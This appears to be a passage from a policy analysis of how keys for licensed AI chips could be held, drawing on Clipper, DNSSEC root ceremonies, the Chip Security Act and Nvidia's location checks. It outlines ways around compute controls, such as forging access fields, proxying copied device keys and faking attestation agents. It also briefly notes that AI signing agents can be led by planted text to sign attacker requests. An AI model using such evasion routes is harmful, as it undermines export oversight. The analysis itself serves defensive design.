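Nvidia could lift its mining limit alone because nobody else controlled its keys. Dividing a key among several custodians, so that none can use it alone, prevents this. Two well-known schemes have tried it. In 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, an encryption chip that would let investigators unlock encrypted calls, with two federal agencies each holding half of every key. It found few buyers and was abandoned within a few years. Since 2010 the internet's address system has relied on a signing key that volunteers from around the world help to unlock. That scheme is still running and is now on its third key.

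### How Clipper divided its keys

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) is Matt Blaze's retrospective on the Clipper chip, which he studied in the 1990s as a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The government intended Clipper as a drop-in replacement for chips that used DES, the standard cipher of the time. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which kept it secret. Skipjack keys were 80 bits long and DES keys were 56, so an attacker would have had about 17 million times as many keys to try.

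In return for the stronger cipher, the government would be able to decrypt what the chip encrypted. Each chip had a permanent secret called its unit key, and the government kept a copy. This arrangement is called key escrow, in which a third party holds a key and releases it only under agreed conditions. A unit key encrypted data rather than signing it, but guarding it posed much the same problem as guarding a signing key.

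The two custodians were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Officers from both were to be present in a secure room when the manufacturer programmed the chips. Each agency supplied random numbers for generating the unit keys and took away one half of every key.

Each half was 80 bits long, the same length as the unit key. The key was the exclusive-or of the two halves, which means a bit of the key was 1 if the matching bits of the halves differed and 0 if they were the same. For example, the halves 1010 and 0110 give 1100. Someone with only one half knows nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is another half that would produce it. If the halves had been the first and last 40 bits of the key, a dishonest custodian would have needed to guess only the other 40, or about a trillion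 possibilities.

Before a call, the two chips agreed on a temporary session key and exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field again with a family key that every Clipper chip shared.

1. Investigators with a court order intercept a call and use the family key to open the access field, which gives them the chip's serial number.
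2. They send the number to both custodians and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap.
3. Each custodian releases its half of the unit key, and a special decryption device combines the two.
4. The device recovers the session key from the access field and decrypts the call.
5. When the legal authority expires, the investigators delete the unit key.

Split custody protected a key only while it was in storage, because the whole key existed briefly in the computer that programmed the chip and again in the decryption device. The unit key also never changed, so only the deletion rule prevented investigators who had obtained it for one month's calls from reading any others they had recorded from the same phone.

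### The flaw in the access field

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed how someone could use Clipper's encryption without giving the government access. Working as an unpaid volunteer, Blaze tested a prototype card that used the same system for computer data.

A receiving chip decrypted a message only if the message came with a valid access field. But the chip did not hold the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the field contained the right session key. It could only open the field with the family key and test the 16-bit checksum. A random string passes such a test about once in 65,536 (2^16) tries. A dishonest user could feed random strings to his own chip until one passed, then send that one in place of the genuine field. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept it and decrypt the message. Investigators would find a meaningless serial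 number and would not know which unit key to request.

The search took an average of 42 minutes on Blaze's card. The user had to repeat it for each session key, which made it impractical for phone calls but not for email or stored files. AT&T, which employed Blaze and sold the first Clipper telephone, stressed this difference.

Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist whom the government had picked to help evaluate the technology, told The New York Times (1994) that she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper. NIST (1994) replied to Blaze that the government had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who left their devices alone, but not for anyone who made the effort Blaze described. Since Clipper was voluntary, though, such a person could more easily have bought a different encryption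 product.

The mistake was the short checksum, not how the agencies stored their halves of the key. A 64-bit checksum would have corrected it by stretching the same search to some 22 billion years, but the serial number and session key already filled the other 112 bits of the field, leaving no room for more.

A thief couldn't guess a modern digital signature by trial and error. Petrie's security blocks that share random bits with the licensing authority are closer to Clipper, because an eavesdropper who had seen enough of the bits could guess the rest. Petrie estimates that this would take a year at one guess a second, but it would take 15 days at the speed of Blaze's 1994 card, about 26 guesses a second.

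### The case for escrow and the case against it

The government had a serious argument for Clipper. Strong encryption was about to become cheap, and police could lose a source of evidence that courts had long allowed them. NIST pointed out that most Americans had minimal privacy on their telephones, fax machines and cell phones. Clipper would give them much more, and investigators would still need a warrant. NIST called key escrow the only available technology that offered both privacy and access for investigators with a warrant.

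Computer companies disliked that Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher, was secret and available only in a chip from an approved manufacturer. The chip added to the cost of a product and was no use to companies that sold software. The secrecy also prevented outside experts from checking the cipher for weaknesses.

American companies could export Clipper products, but a foreign customer such as a German bank had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could unlock, whatever American law said about warrants. Splitting the keys between two agencies did not help, because both belonged to that government. Civil liberties groups argued that the split did little to protect Americans either, since both agencies answered to the president. They also feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory once criminals had learned to avoid it.

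In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration would consider escrow systems that used public ciphers and let private custodians hold the keys. Those proposals failed too. The government had bought most of the Clipper phones that AT&T managed to sell.

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government but probably did not decide the outcome. Opponents had been objecting for more than a year by then, and a longer checksum would not have satisfied any of those described above. Nobody is known to have stolen a unit key, but so few phones were in use that there was little to steal. Clipper is therefore poor evidence that two agencies could have kept such keys safe for decades.

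In 1997, eleven cryptographers, including Blaze and Bellovin, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a store of everyone's keys would be valuable enough to attract attackers who had no interest in any single user's key. *Keys Under Doormats*, written by an overlapping group in 2015, repeated the warning and added that investigators want access quickly, which makes it impractical to keep the keys offline or divide them among several holders. The theft of Microsoft's 2016 key, which could open mailboxes all over the world, supports the point about valuable targets. The point about speed matters more for chip licenses, because an authority that has to answer requests all day faces the same pressure to respond quickly.

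### What the internet's root key signs

When someone enters a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. To find example.com, the resolver first asks the root of the Domain Name System (DNS), which refers it to the servers for .com. Those servers then refer it to the ones for example.com. A forged answer can send the user to an impostor's machine, as probably happened to the Iranian victims of the false DigiNotar certificate. Signatures on the answers let a resolver detect forgeries.

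*Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas et al., 2019) describes the chain of trust. Every resolver that checks signatures has a copy of the root's public key as its root of trust. The private half, the root key, signs a short list of the root's own keys. One key on this list, the zone key, signs the root's directory, including a hash of the key for .com. The operators of .com in turn sign a hash of the key for example.com.

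ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, is responsible for the root key, but Verisign does the everyday signing with the zone key, which it replaces every three months. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the arm of ICANN that manages the root, forbids using the root key for anything except signing the list of keys and proving possession of the root key. Each signature on the list is valid for at most 21 days, which limits how long resolvers would accept a stolen zone key after Verisign had replaced it.

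### The signing ceremonies

ICANN keeps the root key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers writes that the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. The policy requires modules certified at the highest level of the older US government standard or the second-highest level of the newer one, while Nvidia's H100 is certified at the second-lowest level.

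About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites to approve the zone keys for a later quarter. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a typical ceremony lasts three to four hours, so the root key is out of storage for perhaps 16 hours a year.

Each site has seven volunteers called cryptographic officers, and three of them must take part before a module can sign. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, which contains a smartcard that helps unlock the module. The officers also watch the procedure and tell the internet community whether the staff followed it.

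The cards have PINs, but IANA's published policy sets every one of them to 11223344, so the PINs evidently don't protect the key. A thief would need to get into the building, the safes and three deposit boxes, which would be hard to do unnoticed. The policy also emphasizes detection, calling "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key completely unacceptable.

Each module contains the whole signing key. The officers hold no part of it, and the three cards only switch the module on, so someone who could defeat the module would not need the officers. In this respect the scheme is weaker than Clipper, which stored keys as separate halves, and than threshold signatures, where no machine needs to have the whole key.

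Another seven volunteers, the recovery key share holders, would be needed only after a disaster. Each keeps a smartcard away from the sites, and any five of the cards can restore the secret that decrypts backups of the root key. The holders must prove every year that they still have their cards.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 21 volunteers and bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign. The volunteers come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. Three are American, too few to unlock the key by themselves or to prevent the others from restoring it. But both sites are in the United States, and some members of the internet community want ICANN to move one elsewhere. The volunteers could refuse to attend a ceremony, but they could not stop a government from seizing the modules that hold the key.

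ICANN also publishes scripts, logs and photographs of the ceremonies, along with reports from independent auditors, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*. These records show outsiders what happened at each ceremony, but they would not reveal a copy of the key made at another time. Confidence in the key therefore still depends partly on the building, the modules and the staff.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the arrangement when the volunteers could not travel. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists ceremonies in April 2020 and February 2021 that each approved zone keys for three quarters instead of one. ICANN could approve the keys this early because it knew months ahead exactly what it would need to sign.

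### The first replacement, a year late

When the root key was introduced in 2010, people generally expected ICANN to replace it after five years. Planning began in 2013, paused while the US government prepared to give up its oversight of ICANN's work, and resumed in 2015. The planners had reason to be careful, because a resolver without the new key would treat every signed answer as a forgery. In the worst case, up to 13% of internet users might have been unable to look up any address.

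Most resolvers could update themselves. ICANN would add the new key to the root's list of keys, which was signed with the old key, and a resolver would start to trust the new key after seeing it there for 30 days without a break. The delay is a defense because a thief with the old key could otherwise make resolvers trust his own key immediately.

ICANN published the new key in July 2017 and planned to start signing with it on 11 October, but postponed the change two weeks before that date. A new feature of resolver software had been reporting which keys each resolver trusted. According to Larson (2017), *Root KSK roll delayed*, about 5% of the roughly 12,000 addresses that sent reports that September trusted only the old key. Some of their operators probably believed that their resolvers had updated automatically. Larson, ICANN's head of research, wrote that there was no pressure to go ahead,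 because ICANN was still confident that the old key was secure. If the old key had been stolen, ICANN would have had to choose between continuing to use it and disconnecting an unknown number of users.

The reports then got worse, and by early 2018 a large share of the reporting addresses seemed to trust only the old key. Many had sent just one report. Müller and colleagues noticed that these addresses tended to look up the same VPN company, whose service routes users' traffic through another network. The company's app contained its own small resolver, which had the old key but not the new one. Each time a phone with the app changed networks, it could look like another unprepared resolver. The company released updates after the researchers contacted it in April.

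ICANN changed the root key on 11 October 2018. Müller and colleagues followed 35,719 resolvers, and 970 that had been working properly began to reject valid signatures over the next few days. The new key may not have caused every failure. The clearest cases were 359 resolvers that developed a fault and also queried the root for its keys much more often than before. More than 60% of these recovered within an hour, and only three were still faulty when the measurements ended. The change probably also caused an outage at the Irish internet provider Eir. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) mentions only two providers with outages possibly connected to the change.

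ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, then destroyed the copies at its two sites that May and August. This order avoided creating anything like the "ghost certificates" that nobody can revoke.

### The second replacement

The second key also served for eight years. ICANN blamed the delay in replacing it on the pandemic and a move to new HSMs. It had generated a successor in 2023, but the new HSMs required a new key, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the 2023 key as abandoned. ICANN generated another key in April 2024, which appeared in the root's list of keys in January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that sent reports had adopted it.

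ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that it had completed the change as planned and was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German report from the first days after the switch, found no large outages, but it did find an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed addresses, which left email undelivered. The owner of an Asus router reported that its firmware had only the old key.

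Resolvers still trust the old key as well. ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027, and until then a thief with a copy could use it against them. ICANN wants to replace the key about every three years and to publish each new one about two years before it is needed. Resolvers would then already trust a spare if ICANN had to abandon the current key early.

The next change will be harder because ICANN also intends to switch from RSA to ECDSA, another signature method. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes twelve public comments, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will keep to its proposal to introduce a new key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029.

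### Why the root key lasted

The most visible difference between the two schemes is how much the public can observe. Anyone can read the script of a root ceremony, while Clipper depended on a secret cipher and on officials whom outsiders could not watch. Openness has probably helped ICANN keep the trust of countries that might otherwise resent a key stored in the United States. It would have done less for Clipper, because a German bank could have watched NIST lock up its half of the key and still not wanted a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt.

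The precautions are practical because the root key is rarely used. Volunteers can fly in from Chile or Tanzania once or twice a year, but not every day. The custodians of Clipper's keys would have had to respond whenever police had a warrant, and more often as the phones became popular.

The root key's narrow purpose also keeps disputes out of the ceremonies. The officers confirm that the staff are signing the right list and don't have to judge whether anyone deserves a signature. A Clipper custodian, by contrast, released a key so that the government could listen to a particular person, and someone would always have reason to oppose that.

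Consent probably mattered most, although both schemes were voluntary in form. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, and nobody has to run a resolver that checks signatures. Resolver operators who check signatures protect their own users. Buyers declined to pay for Clipper's key escrow, a feature that could only be used against them.

None of this proves that the root key is secure. Sixteen years without a known theft is encouraging, but attackers may have had little reason to steal the key. They would also have to intercept a resolver's traffic to use it, and spies who want to read email have easier ways to do so.

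### Where chip licenses differ

A licensing authority could copy ICANN's safes, witnesses and published logs, but not its schedule of key ceremonies, because in Petrie's examples a million chips would need at least one new signature every second. In the DNS, the zone key does most of the signing. The license key would do the equivalent work in a licensing scheme, and ceremonies for a higher key would not protect it, even though it is the key a smuggler would want.

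ICANN's pandemic solution of signing in advance would not transfer well either. Under Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator could sign nine months of licenses ahead of time, but anyone who obtained them could run the chips for nine months. Under his 2025 design, the nonces would prevent the regulator from signing ahead at all.

The bigger difference is in the incentives to adopt a new key. When a resolver lacks the new root key, its users lose their connections, so its operator hurries to fix it. A chip owner with forged licenses would want to keep the old key. ICANN received misleading readiness reports even though nobody was trying to deceive it, and some chip owners would deliberately send a regulator false ones.

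Clipper is a better guide than the root key to how owners of licensed AI chips might behave. The dishonest user Blaze described had the chip in his hands, wanted its benefits without its restriction, and looked for a response the chip would accept. Clipper needed buyers' consent because they could buy another phone instead. A government that required licenses for every advanced chip would remove that choice and would not need consent, but its check would have to hold against people who had never agreed to it.

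The custodians of a licensing key for AI chips would also have to decide which chips should run. Volunteers like those who witness routine signatures with the internet's root key might have to vote on whether a company or a country could keep using its computers.

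## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

In late 2026, Congress and Nvidia are both working on ways to locate exported AI chips. Neither is proposing that chips need a license to run. A chip that failed a location check, or never responded to one, would keep working, and officials would learn only that something might be wrong. But in the most promising kind of check, the chip responds using its device key, which the chipmaker certifies, so the check depends on some of the same keys as a licensing scheme.

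Both efforts respond to smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

### Measuring distance by delay

An owner who wants to mislead a regulator can alter the location their computer reports. Ping-based location verification instead uses the time a signal takes to travel, which is harder to fake because nothing travels faster than light.

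1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds and the chip needs at least s milliseconds to make the signature, the chip is at most d = 200 × (t − s) / 2 kilometers away.

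Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 12 milliseconds from a chip that takes 2 milliseconds to sign. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light, so a cautious regulator would use 300 km per millisecond instead. The limit would then be 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

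Cables rarely run straight, and busy equipment adds delay, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the signer is close. Because a slow reply may only mean a poor connection, the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest time.

The test is more demanding near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds, not counting the signing time, to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. If the regulator misjudged the signing time by one millisecond, the calculated distance would be off by 100 km.

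The nonce also has to be unpredictable. Otherwise, a chip in Shenzhen could sign the answers in advance, and its owner could store them on a computer in Singapore.

### A copied key in the right country

The timer measures the distance to whichever machine signs the response. If the device key exists only inside the chip, that machine is the chip. But an owner who has copied the key can put it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which will respond correctly and on time while the chip works in Shenzhen.

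Without the key, the owner could still have a computer in Singapore forward each nonce to Shenzhen, but that would add at least 26 milliseconds, and the reply would arrive too late.

To hide a thousand smuggled chips, the owner would have to copy a thousand keys, but one computer could store them all and answer the location checks for every chip. The owner could extract the keys while the servers were at their declared address and then ship the servers to China. Researchers have extracted keys of this kind from Intel's server processors, although extracting them from AI chips would probably be harder.

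An inspector would notice one small computer where the records showed racks of servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining pings with physical inspections that follow up on leads. CSET judged methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found pings more robust than inventory software or video inspections, and cheaper than visiting every site, especially as the number of chips grows.

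They also concluded that location checks have significant shortcomings, which they thought had received too little attention. They saw the benefit of the checks as giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive.

The landmarks would probably need signing keys too, so that nobody could alter the delays they report. A thief with a landmark's key could record short delays for any number of chips without opening a server. The chips in China could supply genuine signatures, however late, and the thief would need to falsify only the times.

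### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect smuggled chips, though not necessarily pings. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that urgency had increased after an indictment the week before, which accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

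The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable with techniques feasible at the time.

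That standard concerns detection, so a chip could meet it without a kill switch or geofencing (disabling the chip outside an approved area).

The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and pings as other options. These attestations are presumably the company's own declarations, not reports signed by a chip. The Commerce Department would decide which options to require. If it required only audits, the system would not depend on any keys.

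Rehman, who says he has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This is a serious weakness if owners can copy device keys, because surprise visits are one of the few ways to catch them. With a month's notice, an owner might be able to borrow enough servers to fill the empty racks. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is too long and notes that the 2025 version of the bill had shorter deadlines.

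### Its progress through Congress

The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. In *Tech* (2026), Senator Jim Banks's office reproduced a July news report that the Chip Security Act would be in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, a package of changes prepared by the senators in charge of the bill. According to the report, the package also included a temporary ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and a bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

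*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's bill had passed only in the Armed Services Committee. The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, publicly supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

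As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so the Chip Security Act was not law and negotiators could still change its terms. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

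### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that might satisfy part of the law. In December 2025, it announced an optional service to help data center operators monitor their GPUs. The customer installs a software agent that sends data on power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The agent can read this information but can't change how a GPU works. In the same announcement, Nvidia said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

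The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold.

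Nvidia apparently began with a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

Nvidia has power over these companies mainly because they want to buy more chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new export rules would delay honest customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped get approval. A smuggler who has already bought his chips has no such incentive and can leave the agent off.

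### Nvidia's keys and Nvidia's checks

According to Nvidia, the tool checks that a GPU is genuine and has not been tampered with. Once a day, or on request, the agent obtains measurements of the GPU's configuration, signed using "on-device certificates" that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent sends these measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

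On its product page, Nvidia says the agent signs the evidence, but the private key used to sign is presumably inside the GPU. If the agent had the key, anyone who controlled the server could copy it without special equipment.

Nvidia certifies the device keys, sets the values that a genuine chip should report, and runs the service that checks those values. A thief could use the private keys at the top of this hierarchy to certify fake GPUs, and Nvidia does not explain in its launch post how it guards them.

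CSET recommends a different arrangement for pings, in which a third party certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict, because it may lose a customer by reporting a missing chip. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

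The signed check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100 but does not attest them, so an auditor would have to rely on unsigned data from software the owner runs.

Nvidia has published less about how the tool verifies location. Its launch post describes grouping machines by the location the customer enrolled them under. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delay (latency).

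The value of that measurement depends on what Nvidia times. If it times a fresh signature from the GPU, an owner can't forward the request to China without the reply arriving late. If it times only the agent's connection, the owner could run the agent on a computer in Malaysia and have GPUs in China send it genuine signed evidence, without copying any keys. TEE.fail used a similar trick to present a real Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer.

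Nvidia has made the agent's source code public, which lets customers check what it collects but also makes it easier for an owner to write a convincing imitation. The imitation would have to generate plausible temperatures and power use for chips that were somewhere else.

### How a location check differs from a license to compute

The word "license" already has another meaning in export control. Martin reports that rules BIS issued in November 2026 require companies to get a license before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This license is legal permission for a sale, and the chip never receives it and cannot check it.

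In a location check, the chip signs and a server checks the signature. In Petrie's licensing designs, an authority signs and the chip checks.

| | Ping-based location check | License to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chip, with its device key | The licensing authority, with its license key |
| Who checks the signature | A landmark server | The chip |
| What happens without a valid signature | The regulator may investigate, and the chip keeps working | The chip stops when its allowance runs out |
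| What a thief gains from a copy of the signing key | The ability to answer for one chip | Licenses for every chip that trusts the key |

A government might later combine the two systems and issue licenses only to chips that have passed a location check. An owner with a copied device key could then obtain genuine licenses for a chip in the wrong country, even if the authority's license key never left its hardware security module (HSM).

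Neither a location check nor the November license requirement changes what a chip computes or for whom. In his opening statement, Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass a location check if they were where their owners had declared.

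### The argument over feasibility

When they introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025, its sponsors said the necessary technology existed. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills, wants every exported chip to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had said the opposite in private technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

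Foster has a stake in that answer, but Nvidia has since announced that Fleet Intelligence can verify location, which gives him some support. CSET also considers location checks feasible, at a significant but manageable cost. The association had a better case when it called them "untested", because Nvidia's experience comes mostly from customers who chose the tool to keep their machines healthy, while a smuggler would have a strong reason to look for ways around it.

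### Backdoors and kill switches

The bill had already caused Nvidia trouble in China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

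The following week, Nvidia published a broader argument against proposals to put kill switches in exported chips. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in. It added that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

This argument is stronger against a remote shutdown command than against a location check, which gives the server no control over the chip and doesn't need to be secret. If the method were published, Chinese buyers could see exactly what their chips revealed, but the agency would still object to the tracking itself.

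Petrie's licensing designs don't contain a shutdown command either, but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer much, because an American agency could still leave the buyer with chips that don't work.

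## How the keys of licensed chips would have to be held

AI chips that sign reports or check licenses could lose their keys in the same ways other devices have. The table compares the main cases. It omits Clipper and the internet's root key because nobody is known to have stolen a key from either.

| Key | How it failed | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | Could the owner replace it? | Known exposure |
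|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realtek's driver-signing key (Stuxnet) | Thieves copied it, nobody knows how | An antivirus company | Nearly five months after the first known misuse | Yes, but Windows kept accepting the old key for drivers | About 100,000 infected computers |
| DigiNotar's certificate keys | An intruder used them without copying them | DigiNotar, then a user in Iran | 9 days after the first false certificate for DigiNotar, 49 for the public | Yes, once browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar | 298,140 internet addresses |
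| RSA's token seeds | An intruder probably copied them | RSA | During the attack | Only with new tokens | Up to 40 million tokens |
| SIM card keys | Intelligence agencies reportedly intercepted them | Nobody, until Edward Snowden leaked documents | About five years | Only with new cards | Millions of keys, according to The Intercept |
| Intel attestation key (TEE.fail) | Researchers extracted it from a server they controlled | The researchers | Not applicable | A new key would be open to the same attack | One server, and any number of forged identities |
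| Microsoft's 2016 consumer key | Thieves copied it, nobody knows how | The US State Department | A month after the first known misuse, perhaps two years after the theft | Yes, within days | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts |
| MSI's Boot Guard keys | A ransomware gang stole and published them | Anyone who read the gang's files | No delay once the gang had published | No | 116 MSI models and some from other makers |
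| AMI's test keys (PKfail) | PC makers shipped them, and one leaked on GitHub | AMI, then Binarly | 5 months after the leak for AMI, 18 for the public | Yes, with a firmware update | About 8,000 of 80,000 firmware images |

Owners often learned that a signing key had been compromised from someone else, usually a victim or a security researcher. But a forged chip license would have no victim in a position to see it.

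These attackers took keys from company networks, emails, published files and a server's memory, or used the keys where they were stored, and none of them broke a signature method.

The cases differ most in how hard the failure was to fix, which depended on where the devices stored the trusted key. Microsoft could change its own servers within days, while MSI's devices will trust the leaked Boot Guard keys for the life of the hardware.

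### Why an HSM stops copying but not misuse

A hardware security module (HSM) would have made several of these thefts much harder. But DigiNotar had one, and its intruder sent it signing requests. An HSM usually receives only a digest of whatever it is signing, so it can't check whether a license is for a smuggled chip.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe the same problem with AI agents that sign software for their owners. Moving an agent's keys into hardware stops other programs from copying them. But once the agent has opened a signing session, the hardware can't distinguish a request the owner intended from one an attacker planted in text the agent read. They therefore put five layers of checks in front of the hardware, so that only requests that fit what the owner has committed to in advance reach it.

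A licensing authority could apply such checks more easily because a license has only a few fields. The HSM could receive the whole license and refuse to sign unless the chip was on a list of registered chips, the allowance was below a limit, and the chip was due for a new license. An intruder who controlled the licensing servers would then get only licenses that registered chips were about to receive anyway. Somebody would have to keep the list accurate, and people who don't run the licensing servers would have to sign it. Otherwise the intruder could add smuggled chips.

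These checks would suit Petrie's 2024 design, in which each license names its chip. The random nonces in his 2025 design do not identify a chip, so a registered owner could submit nonces from a smuggler's chips as if they came from his own. Petrie also describes a variant in which each security block builds its nonces from a permanent block ID and a counter, so the authority could see which chip it was licensing. Each block would need about 2,000 antifuse bits to count daily licenses for five years.

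### Limiting what one key unlocks

Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage if a thief copied one. Petrie doesn't propose a batch size, but his main goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. If each key worked for no more than about 10,000 chips, a thief would need more than one key to exceed that number by much. A million chips would need about 100 keys.

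Who gets the chips in each batch also matters, because if one company bought a whole batch, a single stolen key could unlock its entire fleet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody can buy up a batch they have compromised. With 100 batches mixed evenly, a smuggler with 5,000 chips could use a stolen batch key on only about 50 of them. Mixing would also spread the disruption of replacing a key. Each honest owner might have to stop 1% of its chips for a while, whereas without mixing one owner might have to stop all of them.

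The expense comes from keeping the keys apart. MSI had 27 image-signing keys and lost them all to the same gang. An authority with 100 keys would be unlikely to build a vault for each, but keeping ten keys at each of ten sites would limit the loss from one break-in to about 10% of the chips. The authority would have to staff and guard all ten sites and send each request to the right one.

### Several public keys or one threshold signature

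If several custodians had to approve each license, stealing one custodian's key would not be enough to issue one. For example, the rule could require approval from any two of three custodians. A chipmaker could build that rule in two ways.

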